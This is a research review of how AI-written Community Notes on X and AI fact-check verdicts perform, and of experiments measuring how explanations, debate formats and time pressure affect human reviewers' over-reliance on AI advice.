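DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, examined 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together the posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said the claim was false, and many cited the county's results. X displayed none of them. The notes had plenty of ratings, but nearly all had failed to get agreement from raters on both sides of the political divide.

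X also displayed none of the eight notes that defended the false claim. Raters kept every note on this rumour from the public, whether it was right or wrong. Another wrong note came from an X tool in which an AI drafts a note and experienced contributors edit it. The AI had confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites briefly displayed, but not that Pratt had received no votes. The tool later changed the note, and the wrong versions never won approval.

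DiResta has since built an AI that writes notes on election claims and describes two difficulties with it in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). The AI often can't open the best source because many state and local government sites block automated visitors, so it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. Accurate, neutral wording also doesn't guarantee that volunteers will approve a note. DiResta still approves each note before submitting it, so the notes go through two human reviews, and the volunteers may reject a note that DiResta correctly approved.

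Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard checked a sample of X posts spreading 27 false claims and found that 93.1% had no Community Note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 posts had a note, which implies a sample of about 188.

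The 93.1% is a share of posts, although some reports, including NewsGuard's own statement, describe it as a share of false claims. Posts on 23 of the 27 claims (85%) went unflagged. The count doesn't show why a note was missing. In some cases people may have proposed accurate notes that didn't get enough agreement, as in Los Angeles, and in others nobody may have written one. Like NewsGuard's chatbot audits, the study covered only false claims.

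Missing notes were a problem before AI began writing notes. A study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, described in Fortune (2024), found that 209 of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 election (74%) displayed no accurate note. That sample and NewsGuard's are too different to show whether coverage has become worse. After a year of AI writing, far more notes exist, but most of the false claims in NewsGuard's sample still went uncorrected, and writing more notes won't help when raters can't agree on them.

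### What the defenders and the fact-checkers think

Community Notes requires agreement between opponents, a rule that will block some true notes but also makes it hard for one side to push through a false one. The published notes may also persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. DiResta supports the idea of Community Notes for this reason, despite the failure in Los Angeles.

The published data partly support the defenders. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave Li and Bakker's AI notes better average ratings than human ones, although the gap on the right was small. In Purnell's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Other changes on X may have contributed, but the large share of displayed notes written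 by AI suggests that AI writers account for much of the rise.

A displayed note also seems to work. Miller and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In 2024, when critics complained about missing election notes, Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, argued in Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job* that the notes are effective because of their quality.

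The main evidence that the notes are accurate is a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, also cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. This is impressive for volunteers, but the study came out more than a year before the first AI writer and covers a subject with many authoritative sources. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer had a large advantage with raters on health too, so AI notes on vaccines may well be accurate. The Allen study is much weaker evidence about notes on a two-hour-old ballot rumour.

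X could repeat Allen and colleagues' test with AI notes. Outside fact-checkers would judge a random sample of displayed notes without knowing who wrote them. They would also need to judge some rejected and undecided notes to estimate how many true ones the system holds back.

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), based on interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers, reports that they regard community notes and AI writers as tools that can support professionals but not replace them. They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but AI writers do rely on professional work. Purnell found that they often cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and DiResta's AI writer sometimes has to wait for sources like these to publish before it can propose a note.

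## Experiments in which people see the AI's verdict

Researchers can test how an AI's verdict affects people's judgments by showing it to some people, chosen at random, while others judge the same claims without it. Data from X don't allow this comparison because they can't show how a volunteer would have judged a post without the AI's note. In experiments, researchers also know which verdicts are wrong, so they can measure the catch rate and the false overturn rate directly.

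### Quicker answers, more missed errors

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, with no time limit. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia pages to fool others. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Each of five groups saw something different:

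| What people saw | People correct when ChatGPT was right | People correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages, the verdict and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides, without a verdict | 73% | 56% |

People who saw ChatGPT's explanation were right 74% of the time overall, and people who saw the passages were right 73% of the time. But people took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages. In an hour, one person could judge about 59 claims with explanations or 24 with passages.

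The averages are similar, but on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanation did 14 percentage points worse than people with no help, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Their catch rate was 35% and their false overturn rate was 13%, a ratio of 2.7. When an AI is wrong 22% of the time, reviewers improve on its accuracy only if this ratio is above 3.5, so these people would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict. With only 16 people in each group, though, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

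In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment, with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In both groups, some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could choose whether to see them, and some saw fact-checks by people.

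ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed three, called four false and was unsure about 13. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't improve it, while human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. The human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, so much of the gap is probably because ChatGPT confirmed so few of them.

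The results for particular verdicts are more useful to a newsroom. When people had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. This suggests that showing "unsure" beside a claim can do more harm than showing nothing, although two headlines are thin evidence. People who chose to open the fact-checks believed more false headlines, even those ChatGPT had labelled correctly, but they may already have differed from those who didn't.

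*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) reported more encouraging results. In the study, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judged eight news items, first alone and then with a truthfulness rating from a simulated AI that was wrong about two of them. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlighted phrases and a readability score, and a third saw an explanation that people had written to imitate what a very good AI might produce.

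The crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% alone to 82% with the AI, above the AI's own 75%. This result, called complementarity, means that they corrected at least 28% of the AI's wrong ratings, or more if they also rejected some right ones. The written explanations helped them most but also encouraged them to trust wrong ratings. Schmitt and colleagues used one clearly true item and one clearly fake one for the AI's two errors to make them easy to detect, so a subtler error would probably have fooled more people. *Beyond Transparency*, which also covers 406 crowdworkers and journalists, reports that explanations made the AI seem clearer and more useful but didn't consistently improve performance.

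### What newer models changed

Researchers have since repeated these comparisons with better models and many kinds of display. Jain and colleagues alone compared ten forms of assistance. The main result has mostly held for single explanations, which lead people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people answers to eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and most of the links led to accurate pages. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 people with a high-school education to judge a reasoning model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of these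 answers were also wrong. The participants couldn't solve most of the problems themselves, so, like a reviewer who has no time to investigate a claim, they usually had to judge an answer they couldn't check.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) came closest to real fact-checking. Its 208 participants saw eight claims from sites such as Snopes and Full Fact, with verdicts from a mid-sized open model. Again, half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, far more than a live reviewer gets, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They chose between using the verdict and doing more research, so they could hold back a verdict but not reverse it.

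| Experiment | What people saw | Wrong answers they rejected or held back | Right answers they rejected or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 22% | 33% |
| | Answer and explanation | 17% | 22% |
| | Answer and sources | 32% | 27% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 23% | 20% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 47% | 39% |
| | Explanation for the answer | 42% | 25% |
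| | Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |
| Warren and colleagues | Verdict and certainty score | 64% | 27% |
| | Explanation of the verdict as well | 61% | 24% |
| | Explanation of the uncertainty as well | 68% | 29% |

In all three experiments, adding an explanation in favour of the AI's answer lowered both percentages. The change was small in Warren and colleagues' experiment and may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues' catch rates were low partly because they kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer.

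In Kim and colleagues' experiment, showing sources without an explanation raised the catch rate by ten points and lowered the false overturn rate by six, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation removed most of the gain in the catch rate.

In one experiment, by contrast, explanations reduced people's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw an AI's explanations agreed with 89% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, both the highest rates among the four groups. They answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answers.

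The type of task may account for this. An LSAT question contains almost everything needed to answer it, so people can check each step of an explanation against the text. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. A claim about violent crime doesn't contain the crime figures, so people can't tell from the explanation alone whether it quotes them correctly.

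### How a fluent explanation lets an error through

Ratings collected by Kim and colleagues suggest how the process starts. People rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses had an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so people had no more reason to look further when the answer was wrong. They were likely to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers given without an explanation or sources, but only 28% of those given with an explanation.

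People who feel satisfied then open less of the evidence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of people without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the sources were links to outside pages, people opened a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had any. Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to make people much more willing to read it.

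If people don't open the evidence, they have to judge the explanation by itself. Si and colleagues' participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that GPT-4's explanations also made people more confident in their own judgements, in an experiment where 124 people labelled the political leaning of news.

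People often caught errors because the AI contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where an American politician died and was buried, then gave details that matched the claim. Such contradictions accounted for 41% of the cases in which Si and colleagues' participants judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation. Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, and if so, people will lose one of their best clues even as the number of errors falls.

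Reading the evidence isn't always enough to catch the AI's errors, however. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who had both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages. Yet they were right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. This difference may be due to chance, but an explanation could also affect what people look for in a source. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

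In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who opened fewer documents also did not accept clearly more wrong verdicts. Nearly everyone opened at least some evidence, and some people treated mistakes in the explanation as a reason for doubt. A short explanation may therefore do less harm when the reviewer has the relevant passage beside it. However, Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants treated numbers as a sign of a respectable source. A reviewer who trusted an outdated crime table for that reason would approve the error.

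### Arguments for both sides

A newsroom could also have the AI argue both that a claim is true and that it is false. The reviewer then has to compare two cases instead of following one fluent one.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim, instead of its verdict with an explanation, raised their accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong from 35% to 56%. But it lowered their accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got right from 87% to 73%, so the false overturn rate doubled from 13% to 27%. In the signal-detection model, sensitivity, which measures how well people tell ChatGPT's wrong verdicts from its right ones, barely changed, from about 0.74 to 0.76. People mainly went against ChatGPT's verdict more often, partly because they hadn't seen it.

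Palod and colleagues' results are a little better. Compared with seeing only the answer, seeing arguments for and against it raised the catch rate from 47% to 53% and lowered the false overturn rate from 39% to 32%. But people who read the model's raw reasoning were just as accurate overall, at 60.4%, because they caught fewer errors but also rejected fewer right answers. Each group had only 25 people, so it is hard to say which display is better.

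Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four difficult questions, on subjects such as medicine and contract law, with help from an AI chatbot. The chatbot answered three of them correctly. Half of the people first read its arguments for both options. This group did better on the question the chatbot got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Reading the arguments made people move less towards the chatbot's answers in general, with no clear sign that it reduced movement towards wrong answers more than towards right ones.

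Showing both sides therefore raises the catch rate, but much of the gain comes from people rejecting more verdicts, whether right or wrong. This does more harm when the AI is usually right. If Si and colleagues' rates applied to 1,000 verdicts with 100 errors, reviewers shown both sides would correct 56 errors and introduce 243 new ones, while reviewers shown a single explanation would correct 35 and introduce 117. A newsroom trying the method should probably use it only for verdicts that an editor already considers risky.

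The method also works best when the true side is more convincing, which an AI can't guarantee. One false claim used by Si and colleagues was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT's argument against the claim correctly put him fifth, but its argument in favour simply repeated that he was third, citing Wikipedia. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. They found no consistent advantage for the truth, although a later correction could undo the false belief.

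### Deciding first, warnings and training

Asking reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the AI's gives them something to compare it with. The experiments by Schmitt and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues asked every participant to do this, so neither can show whether it raised the catch rate. It didn't stop people from following wrong answers. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the odds that people gave to the AI's answer more than doubled on average when that answer was wrong, and rose about four and a half times when it was right. Deciding first also takes time, and a first guess about an unfamiliar claim may be unreliable. Without help, Si and colleagues' participants were right only 59% of the time.

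Recchia and colleagues gave all participants a general warning that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants were still less accurate than the AI, at 71% compared with 75%. Because everyone got the warning, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Warren and colleagues tested more specific warnings. A low certainty score reduced people's use of verdicts from 63% to 47%. The researchers had chosen the claims so that verdicts with low scores were right as often as those with high scores, so the score couldn't help anyone judge which verdicts to doubt. Written explanations of the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect. In the table above, people who saw them held back slightly more wrong verdicts and slightly more right ones, as one would expect if they had only become more cautious. Palod and colleagues describe a similar result from Bo and colleagues,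 who tried several interventions on people taking advice from language models and found that these reduced over-reliance but didn't make people better at knowing when to rely on the AI.

The evidence on training is also indirect. Recchia and colleagues' participants spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial that taught them to question the AI, for example by asking for specific facts first and then for detailed reasoning. In 40 of the 72 cases where people answered correctly although the AI's original answer was wrong, they had drawn out contradictions or combined what they learned from different questions. But everyone took the tutorial, so its effect on the catch rate is unknown. A reviewer at a live debate also has no time for a long conversation with the AI. Schmitt and colleagues found that journalists with higher media literacy were less likely to follow wrong ratings, but the study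 only measured literacy, so the more literate journalists may simply have been more experienced.

An experiment could test all three remedies by giving each to a random half of the reviewers and reporting both the catch rate and the false overturn rate. Without the false overturn rate, a remedy that merely makes reviewers suspicious would look like a success.

### Would professional fact-checkers do better?

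Nearly all the participants were lay people, the main exception being the 27 journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment. The journalists were right 88% of the time alone and 89% with the AI, whichever version they saw, and they followed its wrong ratings much less often than the crowdworkers did. With only eight to ten journalists for each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the explanations.

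Professionals may catch more errors because they know the subject and routinely look for the original source. They also have a reputation to protect, whereas Palod and colleagues paid participants an extra 25 cents for each correct judgement. But working conditions could reduce this advantage, because a fact-checker who approves mostly correct verdicts all evening has less reason to suspect the next one. In most of these experiments, by contrast, 22% to 50% of the AI's answers were wrong, and each person judged no more than 20 answers.

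If a newsroom's AI is wrong only 10% of the time, reviewers must have a catch rate nine times their false overturn rate to break even. The highest ratio among lay participants in these experiments was about 4.4, for the LSAT explanations, and most ratios were below 3.

The journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' study may have done better, but their average accuracy is consistent with very different ratios of the share of wrong ratings corrected to the share of right ratings rejected. If they rejected 4% of the right ratings, they must have corrected about 68% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 17. If they rejected 10%, they must have corrected about 86%, a ratio just under nine.

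## Experiments that put reviewers under time pressure

A reviewer at a live debate may have twenty seconds for a verdict, while Warren and colleagues gave their participants up to five minutes. Few experiments, if any, have tested professional fact-checkers reviewing AI verdicts under time pressure. The best evidence comes from studies that set deadlines for people doing other tasks with an AI's help, such as examining tumour images or solving logic puzzles.

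### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. Each judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI, a working cell detector, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

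Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert switched from the side they had chosen alone to the AI's side. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38. The switches that introduced errors occurred in 19 of the 280 estimates with a countdown and 19 of the 280 without one, about 7% each.

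After a harmful switch, errors averaged 27.8 percentage points from the true figure under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as descriptive because too few cases were left for the usual tests. The errors also varied widely. Even if all 38 cases were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so a gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

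The 7% figure is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, not just those where it was wrong. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for, say, four of the 20 images, the experts made 112 estimates with wrong advice, and the 38 harmful switches would be 34% of those. Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 23% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later, and no comparison group repeated the task without the AI.

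Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved towards the AI's estimate. If an expert says 20% alone, the AI says 40%, and the expert's final answer is 30%, the expert has moved halfway and scores 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. At these averages, an expert who starts 20 points away from the AI would move 10.8 points with the countdown instead of 9.6 without it.

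Shifting an estimate by one extra point seldom moves it across the 25% line, which may be why hurried experts relied on the AI more without making more harmful switches. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that greater reliance also explains the larger errors, but such a small average shift could hardly explain most of an 8-point difference.

The AI helped the experts overall, including when they were in a hurry. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The countdown seems to have increased their error less when they had the AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

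### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, looks at experts who were wrong before they saw the AI's estimate. It also had 28 experts with the same backgrounds, 20 images and a ten-second countdown, so the two papers probably describe one experiment and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The earlier paper adds that the image blurred when a quarter of the time was left, but that experts could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

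When the AI erred in the same direction as the expert and the two estimates were at most 15 points apart, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer. When they were further apart, its weight was 0.43. The experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own wrong one (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24). This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

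This bias was weaker with the countdown, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected it to be stronger. For each extra point between the AI's estimate and an expert's original one, the expert's final answer was on average 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. Hurried experts therefore held on to their own estimates less when the AI disagreed.

The drop from 0.65 to 0.56 may be another measure of the same small increase in reliance, rather than a separate finding about confirmation bias. An expert who always moves 35% of the way towards the AI leaves 65% of the gap, whatever its size, and so produces a figure of 0.65 without favouring agreement. Moving 44% of the way produces 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues compared the weights for close and distant advice to rule out this general problem, but they didn't repeat that comparison with and without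 the countdown.

The experts' own confidence was almost the same with and without the countdown. With the AI's help, their confidence averaged 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. If a newsroom relies on reviewers to say when they feel unsure, hurried reviewers may do so no more often than usual.

### Puzzles, timers and bad advice

Time pressure had a much larger effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), where lay people solved logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed a sick alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the participant had to choose the best medicine. An AI recommended the best one 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a short reason. A second-best medicine earned half a point, so the AI alone would have scored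 70%.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for each puzzle. The puzzle timer counted down from 60 seconds and turned red at zero, but people could keep working after that. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation from the start, while others had to give their own answer first and could then change it.

| | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timers | Score, without → with timers | Flawed recommendations followed, without → with timers |
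|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | |
| AI's answer shown from the start | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

When the AI's answer was on screen from the start, people under time pressure followed 59% of the flawed recommendations instead of 41%. Swaroop and colleagues call this over-reliance, but their measure also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The overall score fell by only three points, partly because half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point.

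Following the AI more may have been sensible, because the timers cut the score of people without the AI by 15 points while the AI's advice stayed as good as before. This is a problem for human oversight, though. Newsrooms employ reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes, and a reviewer who is right to defer to the AI under a deadline can still add very little.

In this experiment, the share of flawed recommendations that people didn't follow fell from 59% to 41%. If a reviewer's catch rate fell from 59% to 41% too, and the AI was wrong 10% of the time, the highest false overturn rate at which review breaks even would fall from 6.6% to 4.6%. The reviewer's actual false overturn rate might also fall, since people who defer more also reject fewer good answers. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often people rejected good recommendations, so the net effect on review isn't clear.

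A smaller experiment, with 159 people, found a smaller difference. Each person worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without timers. When the AI's answer was shown from the start, people followed 51% of the flawed recommendations without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with timers kept up the fast pace after the timers were removed, which made the two conditions too similar to compare well. Fact-checkers who have been working under time pressure might also keep rushing after it ends.

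People who followed a lot of flawed advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Under time pressure, the half of participants who followed flawed advice less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without the AI. The other half didn't beat the AI. This comparison is partly circular, because following bad advice lowers a person's score, but the pattern held when Swaroop and colleagues grouped people by their behaviour in the first half of the session and scored them only on the second.

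For the half of participants who relied more on the AI, the order of the answers seemed to matter most on hard puzzles. Among people who got a mixture of formats under time pressure, this half scored 70% on hard puzzles when they had to answer first and 55% when the AI's answer came first. The less reliant half did about as well either way, and answering first only slowed them down. Swaroop and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but a newsroom could try something similar. It could plant wrong verdicts to find out which reviewers tend to follow the AI, then have the software ask those reviewers for their own view before showing a doubtful verdict.

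### The answer that is already there

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to form their own view and how long they had to weigh the AI's advice. Participants did spatial reasoning and estimated counts, giving an initial answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. Those with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of more time for the initial answer depended on the task.

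Participants with less time to weigh the advice deferred to it less, which looks like the opposite of the puzzle result. The order of the answers may well explain the difference. Cao and colleagues' participants had already given an answer when they saw the AI's, and they generally stuck to it. To change it, they had to compare the two answers and decide which was wrong, and a short deadline interrupts that work. When the AI's answer is on screen from the start, accepting it takes no further work.

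Swaroop and colleagues describe a similar process as anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and, under pressure, stop adjusting it too early. The pathology results fit this, because the experts saw the AI's estimate immediately and had given their own two weeks earlier. An experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on predicting students' performance also fits, because people disagreed more often with wrong AI predictions when they had 25 seconds instead of 10 (cited in Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026, *What's the Difference?*).

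This explanation doesn't fit all the results. In the puzzle experiment, people who answered first also followed flawed advice somewhat more often under the timers, 44% instead of 36%. That increase is uncertain, and the timers also left them less time to work out their own answer. Older studies of automation had mixed results too. Rosbach and colleagues mention one by Rice and colleagues that found more reliance under time limits, and one by Rieger and Manzey that found less.

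If the explanation is broadly right, asking a hurried reviewer to decide first would protect against some of the AI's errors but make the reviewer's own errors harder to correct. This could be a good trade-off for a crime reporter checking a claim about crime. It looks much worse for a reviewer who knows little about the subject and can only guess.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 lay people choose a diagnosis for short descriptions of symptoms and then hear an AI's recommendation, with no deadline. People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted it and 1.2% of the time when the AI agreed. They also took longer to decide after a contradiction. This suggests that reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's verdict will need the most time for claims on which they disagree with it, and a fixed twenty seconds per claim does not allow for that.

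The effect of time pressure may also depend on how the AI explains its advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people sorted online reviews into spam and genuine ones, a task closer to fact-checking than judging tumour images is. Pressure from time limits and financial incentives improved people's use of the AI's advice with some types of explanation and worsened it with others. A newsroom therefore can't assume that an explanation that helps reviewers when they have plenty of time will still help them under a deadline.

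### Physicians trained to question AI

Professionals with a looser deadline and special training can also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

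Physicians who received only error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second. If these averages cover all six cases, and the flawed advice in three cases did not lower accuracy on the other three, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional.

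The trial limited time but didn't vary it. Both groups had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so the results can't show whether a shorter deadline would have made the physicians defer more to the advice. They do show that bad advice can mislead trained professionals even when they have several minutes for each decision and other resources available.

The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap between the groups may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. For example, if unaided physicians would have correctly diagnosed 75% of the three affected cases, about half of the gap on those cases would come from the second group's lack of good advice, and only the rest would be over-reliance in the strict sense. The training didn't prevent the damage, but the trial can't show whether it reduced the damage, because every physician had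 taken the course.

### From tumour cells and puzzles to political claims

Time pressure made people follow much more bad advice in the main puzzle experiment, but it moved the pathologists only slightly further towards the AI's estimates. One likely reason is that the pathologists could finish more of their task in time. An experienced pathologist can estimate tumour cells at a glance, and Rosbach and colleagues based the ten-second limit on the pace of their fastest pilot participant. The puzzle solvers took well over a minute without a time limit, and about 40 seconds with one when the AI's answer came first. People who have only partly worked out an answer have little to compare with the AI's.

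A live reviewer may be in either position, depending on the claim. An economics reporter who hears that unemployment is 9% has a figure in mind before the AI's verdict appears, much like the pathologist. With a claim about a county's spending on roads, the same reporter is closer to the puzzle solver. However, the puzzle solvers had all the rules and symptoms in front of them, while the reporter may need a document that isn't on the screen.

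It is less certain whether hurried people make worse errors as well as more of them. The only direct evidence here is a comparison of two sets of 19 harmful switches. That result is also hard to apply to fact-checking, because a reviewer who approves "accurate" or "inaccurate" can't be off by 28 points instead of 19. A closer equivalent would be letting through errors that do more harm, such as a false accusation of a crime instead of a slightly wrong date, but none of these experiments tested that.

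The evidence that people skip checks is indirect. The pathologists could display coloured dots marking the cells the AI had counted, but Rosbach and colleagues don't report how often anyone did so, with or without the countdown. Swaroop and colleagues recorded answers and times, but shorter times could mean fewer checks or just faster reading.

A deadline can only remove checks that people would otherwise make. Kim and colleagues' participants seldom opened sources even without time pressure, so a deadline could remove far fewer checks from their work than from that of professional fact-checkers who normally open every link. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, which seemed to help, but they were also less likely to follow its advice when it was right.

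The type of deadline differs too. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. Claims pile up in the same way during a live debate, so reviewers have a reason to approve a claim quickly even when they could spend a minute on it. Swaroop and colleagues came closer to this kind of pressure by asking people to solve as many puzzles as possible in the session and paying a bonus to the best performer in each condition.

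A newsroom could test its reviewers by giving them the same verdicts, some of them known to be wrong, with a random half due in twenty seconds and the rest in two minutes. It would need to count the wrong verdicts reviewers catch and the correct ones they overturn, and log which links they open. It would need about 120 judgements of wrong verdicts at each speed to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 59% to 41%. Twelve reviewers could supply these if each judged ten wrong verdicts at each speed, but the newsroom would probably need more than 120 because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar.

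Such a test should also let reviewers hold a verdict back, a choice the pathologists and puzzle solvers didn't have. If people under pressure tend to stay with whatever takes no further work, a lot depends on what the software does when the twenty seconds run out. If it publishes any verdict the reviewer hasn't rejected, it will let through errors the reviewer had no time to examine. If it withholds any verdict the reviewer hasn't approved, it will stop those errors but also keep many correct verdicts off the screen.

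## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

When a reviewer's twenty seconds run out, the software could publish the verdicts with high confidence scores and withhold the rest. This would reduce errors only if verdicts with high scores are right more often, which depends partly on where the scores come from.

### Three ways to get a score

The quickest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it as a number along with the verdict. This adds only a few words to the output and works with any model. But *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which these stated numbers were less accurate than scores read from inside the model.

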